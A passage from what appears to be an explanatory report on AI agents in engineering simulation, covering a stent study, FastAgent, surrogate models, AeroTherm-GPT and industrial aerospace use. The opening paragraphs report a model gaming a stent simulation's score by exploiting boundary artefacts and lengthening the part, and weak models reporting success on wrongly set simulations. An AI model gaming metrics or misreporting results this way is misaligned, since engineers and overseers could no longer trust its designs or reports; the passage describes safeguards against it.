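Language models can make similar mistakes. The stent simulation held the part in place at three points, which put artificial strain on the nearby crowns. Given the numbers without the physical description, GPT-6 Astra moved a link away from one of these crowns. This avoided the artificial strain but didn't improve the stent, which shortened 66% more as it expanded. In other trials, the model lengthened the stent, which reduces the percentage of shortening without any real benefit, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

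As further precautions, they fixed the score and limits before the run, calculated the score both with and without the six crowns next to the supports, and kept the simulation settings out of the agent's control, much as PHACT reserves fixed quantities for the harness. In a separate test, where models had to set up a simulation of a simple bar, the weakest models accepted settings that measured the wrong thing and reported success.

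A second simulator protects against these errors only if the search doesn't use it. If a team rejects one finalist after another until a design passes, the team starts selecting for the second simulator's errors too. Likewise, a developer should keep at least one simulator out of the training reward and use it only for evaluation. Physical tests can reveal errors that all the simulations share. For the lug, a team could search with finite-element analysis, test a few finalists in a separate program with loads from another source, and then break a real lug in the laboratory.

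### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive checks

A search may consider thousands of designs, too many to run a computationally intensive simulation on each. *FastAgent* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between programs that need different amounts of computation. Its industrial problem came from making turbine blades. A foundry forms a ceramic shell around a wax blade, then melts the wax out with steam, and the expanding wax can crack the shell. The wax could drain through any combination of 17 outlets, which gives 131,072 possible layouts.

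A fast solver screened all the layouts. The agent sent 11 of them to Fluent, a standard program for detailed flow simulation, and three of those to Abaqus to calculate cracking. The layout the agent chose, Sparse-6, reduced the simulated crack opening by 96% compared with the original.

The agent also used a coarse calculation to find the moment of greatest risk, but used Fluent to find when the wax would finish melting. The coarse calculation's estimate of the moment of greatest risk was within 0.044% of Fluent's, and it took about 81% fewer steps than a detailed calculation. But its estimate of when the wax would finish melting was off by 12.1%, about twice the allowed error.

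The fast solver's ranking only roughly matched Fluent's. On the 11 layouts simulated with both, the rank correlation was 0.445, where 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.645 after Chen and colleagues used the Fluent results to adjust the solver, but they measured this on the same 11 layouts. Sparse-6 is therefore a good compromise among the three layouts that reached the last stage, but there could be better ones among the 131,072. The selection effect also grows with the number of candidates. With 131,072 candidates, the simulator in the lug calculation would understate the winner's stress by about 22%.

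The last stage revealed a danger that the flow results alone understated. In one layout, pressure exposure on the critical edge was only 3.8% higher than in another, but the largest crack opened 76% wider. The agent had used all three programs to choose the layout, so none of them could independently check the final choice, though a trial with a real shell could.

Most of the speed came from the fast solver. When the researchers gave FastAgent and a general-purpose agent the same evidence, FastAgent took the prescribed action at all 19 decision points and the general-purpose agent did so at 18. The miss was on an important type of case, in which a simulated flow matched the reference value to within 0.17% at one moment but was still changing, so the agreement was partly luck. FastAgent sent the case back for more simulation, while the general-purpose agent carried on.

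Another way to run fewer simulations is to use a learned predictor, also called a *surrogate*. Menon, Jekel and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories used one to study the jets of copper that form after a high-speed impact (*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, 2026). The surrogate evaluates a design in about 10 milliseconds, about 180,000 times faster than the full simulation, which takes 30 minutes. Its average error was below 5% on designs not in its training data.

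Training the surrogate had required 1,024 full simulations, or 512 hours if run one after another. Building one for a single problem therefore makes sense only if the agent would otherwise run more than about 1,000 simulations. Here the surrogate already existed, and each search by the agents used only 30 to 40 evaluations.

All five searches for the smallest jet found the best known design, but the five searches for the largest jet settled on a good design and missed the best one. The agents' designs for the largest jet were at the limits of the allowed shapes, where a surrogate has training data on only one side. Full simulations confirmed that the surrogate had identified the right region, but Menon and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable outside its training range and recommend running full simulations of the best candidates.

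In a larger project, their agents planned and analysed about 1,800 full simulations of two mixing fluids, and a person approved each new batch. Earlier agents without that approval step had wasted computing time on badly planned runs. Human approval prevented this waste and did not stop the agents from finding useful experiments. The best result came from the smallest batch, of 60 simulations, in which the agents tested whether settings that worked for one design would work with features of another.

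A team can also ask a language model where a method that uses little compute is likely to be wrong. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a piece of metal under load. A simple model that assumes stress is proportional to strain works well until the metal starts to deform permanently, and then the model's error grows rapidly. An expert knows this before running any compute-intensive simulation.

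In their method, the expert describes what the low-compute model leaves out. The language model then compares pairs of designs and predicts which one needs the larger correction, or abstains if it can't. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a correction across all the designs, and a few compute-intensive simulations determine its weight. If the language model's comparisons are backwards, those simulations can reverse the correction.

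On a battery design problem, this cut by 61% a measure of how far the search fell short of the best design. The quality of the expert's description accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance between test conditions, and the choice of language model for about 2%. For the lug, the description could list the effects that the average-stress formula leaves out, and the agent could run finite-element analysis only on lugs where those effects matter.

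### Training a model to write heat-shield simulations

Aerospace engineers have trained a model for a related task, writing the simulation itself. AeroTherm-GPT, which Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AeroTherm-GPT*, built from Llama-3-70B, produces programs that calculate how heat moves through the protective layers of a hypersonic vehicle. The training had three stages:

- The model imitated 8,500 worked examples, all of which had passed every automatic check.
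- It learned to prefer better versions of its work over worse ones, using 4,206 records of repairs.
- The researchers trained a scoring model on 12,400 partly repaired programs to predict which repairs would succeed.

AeroTherm-GPT requires each simulation to pass five gates in order, which check the units, the physical values, the numerical stability, whether the program runs, and whether the record of sources and conversions is complete. When a gate fails, the system repairs the earliest likely cause first. In one example, an error in a table made a material's conductivity 100 times too high, which made the simulation unstable. AeroTherm-GPT corrected the conductivity first, and all the gates passed. A version that started with the last symptom made eight repairs, such as shortening the time step, but never fixed the conductivity.

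| System | Simulations that passed every gate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 at high reasoning, without the repair system | 48.0% |
| Repair system, without the special training | 46.8% |
| Repair system with training, but without cause-first repairs | 76.2% |
| Full AeroTherm-GPT | 88.7% |

The preference training reduced the average number of repairs per task from 1.31 to 0.58, and the model made fewer mistakes on its first attempt. The harness still ran every gate after training, as Yu recommends.

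The gates check the simulation program rather than the heat shield. The system scored 84.7% on matching a reference solution to within 2%, lower than the share that passed every gate, which suggests that some programs passed and still gave wrong temperatures. Most of the simulation tasks involved heat flowing in one direction through simple slabs. Success fell to 72.4% for shields with at least five layers in extreme conditions and 67.7% for unusual materials, with only about 30 tasks in each group. Some failures occurred because nobody had written a rule for the material.

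### How aerospace teams use AI now

In a 2026 competition at MIT, students had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with AI as their main engineering partner. According to MIT AeroAstro, 31 students in seven teams aimed to build engines that could produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and complete five 60-second runs. They also had to test a smaller version of the combustor to show that their design was safe. *Can AI build a jet engine?* (MIT News, 2026) describes how one team won by successfully firing its engine.

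Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can greatly speed up safety-critical engineering but that engineers' judgement is still decisive. Manufacturing was the slowest step. If design becomes much faster but building and testing do not, teams will have more untested proposals, and choosing which ones to test will matter more. No team in the competition worked without AI, so it does not show how much time the tools saved or how many mistakes they caused.

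Most public information about industrial use comes from companies describing their own products. Beyond Aero, a French company developing a six-seat hydrogen-electric aircraft, announced a system called AeroAI in November 2026. The company told Corporate Jet Investor that its agents draft analyses, propose designs and trace the effects of changes, but that a named engineer reviews and signs every output (*Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development*, 2026). Co-founder Valentin Chomel said the AI never validates or releases anything by itself.

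Chomel also said that the part of the system that explores designs can make errors, such as turning a plus sign into a minus when a reference point is wrong. If a load has the wrong sign, a stress analysis could test a lug in compression when the real load puts it in tension. An engineer who reviewed only the result might miss the error.

The company's figures do not show whether the system makes design safer. The company says AeroAI cuts the engineer-hours needed per page of certification documents by more than 200%, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%. Its figure of under 24 hours to work out the effects of a design change is a target rather than a measured result; Chomel put the industry average at 17 days. A more useful figure for safety would be the share of deliberately planted errors that the agents and the reviewing engineers catch before a design goes out.
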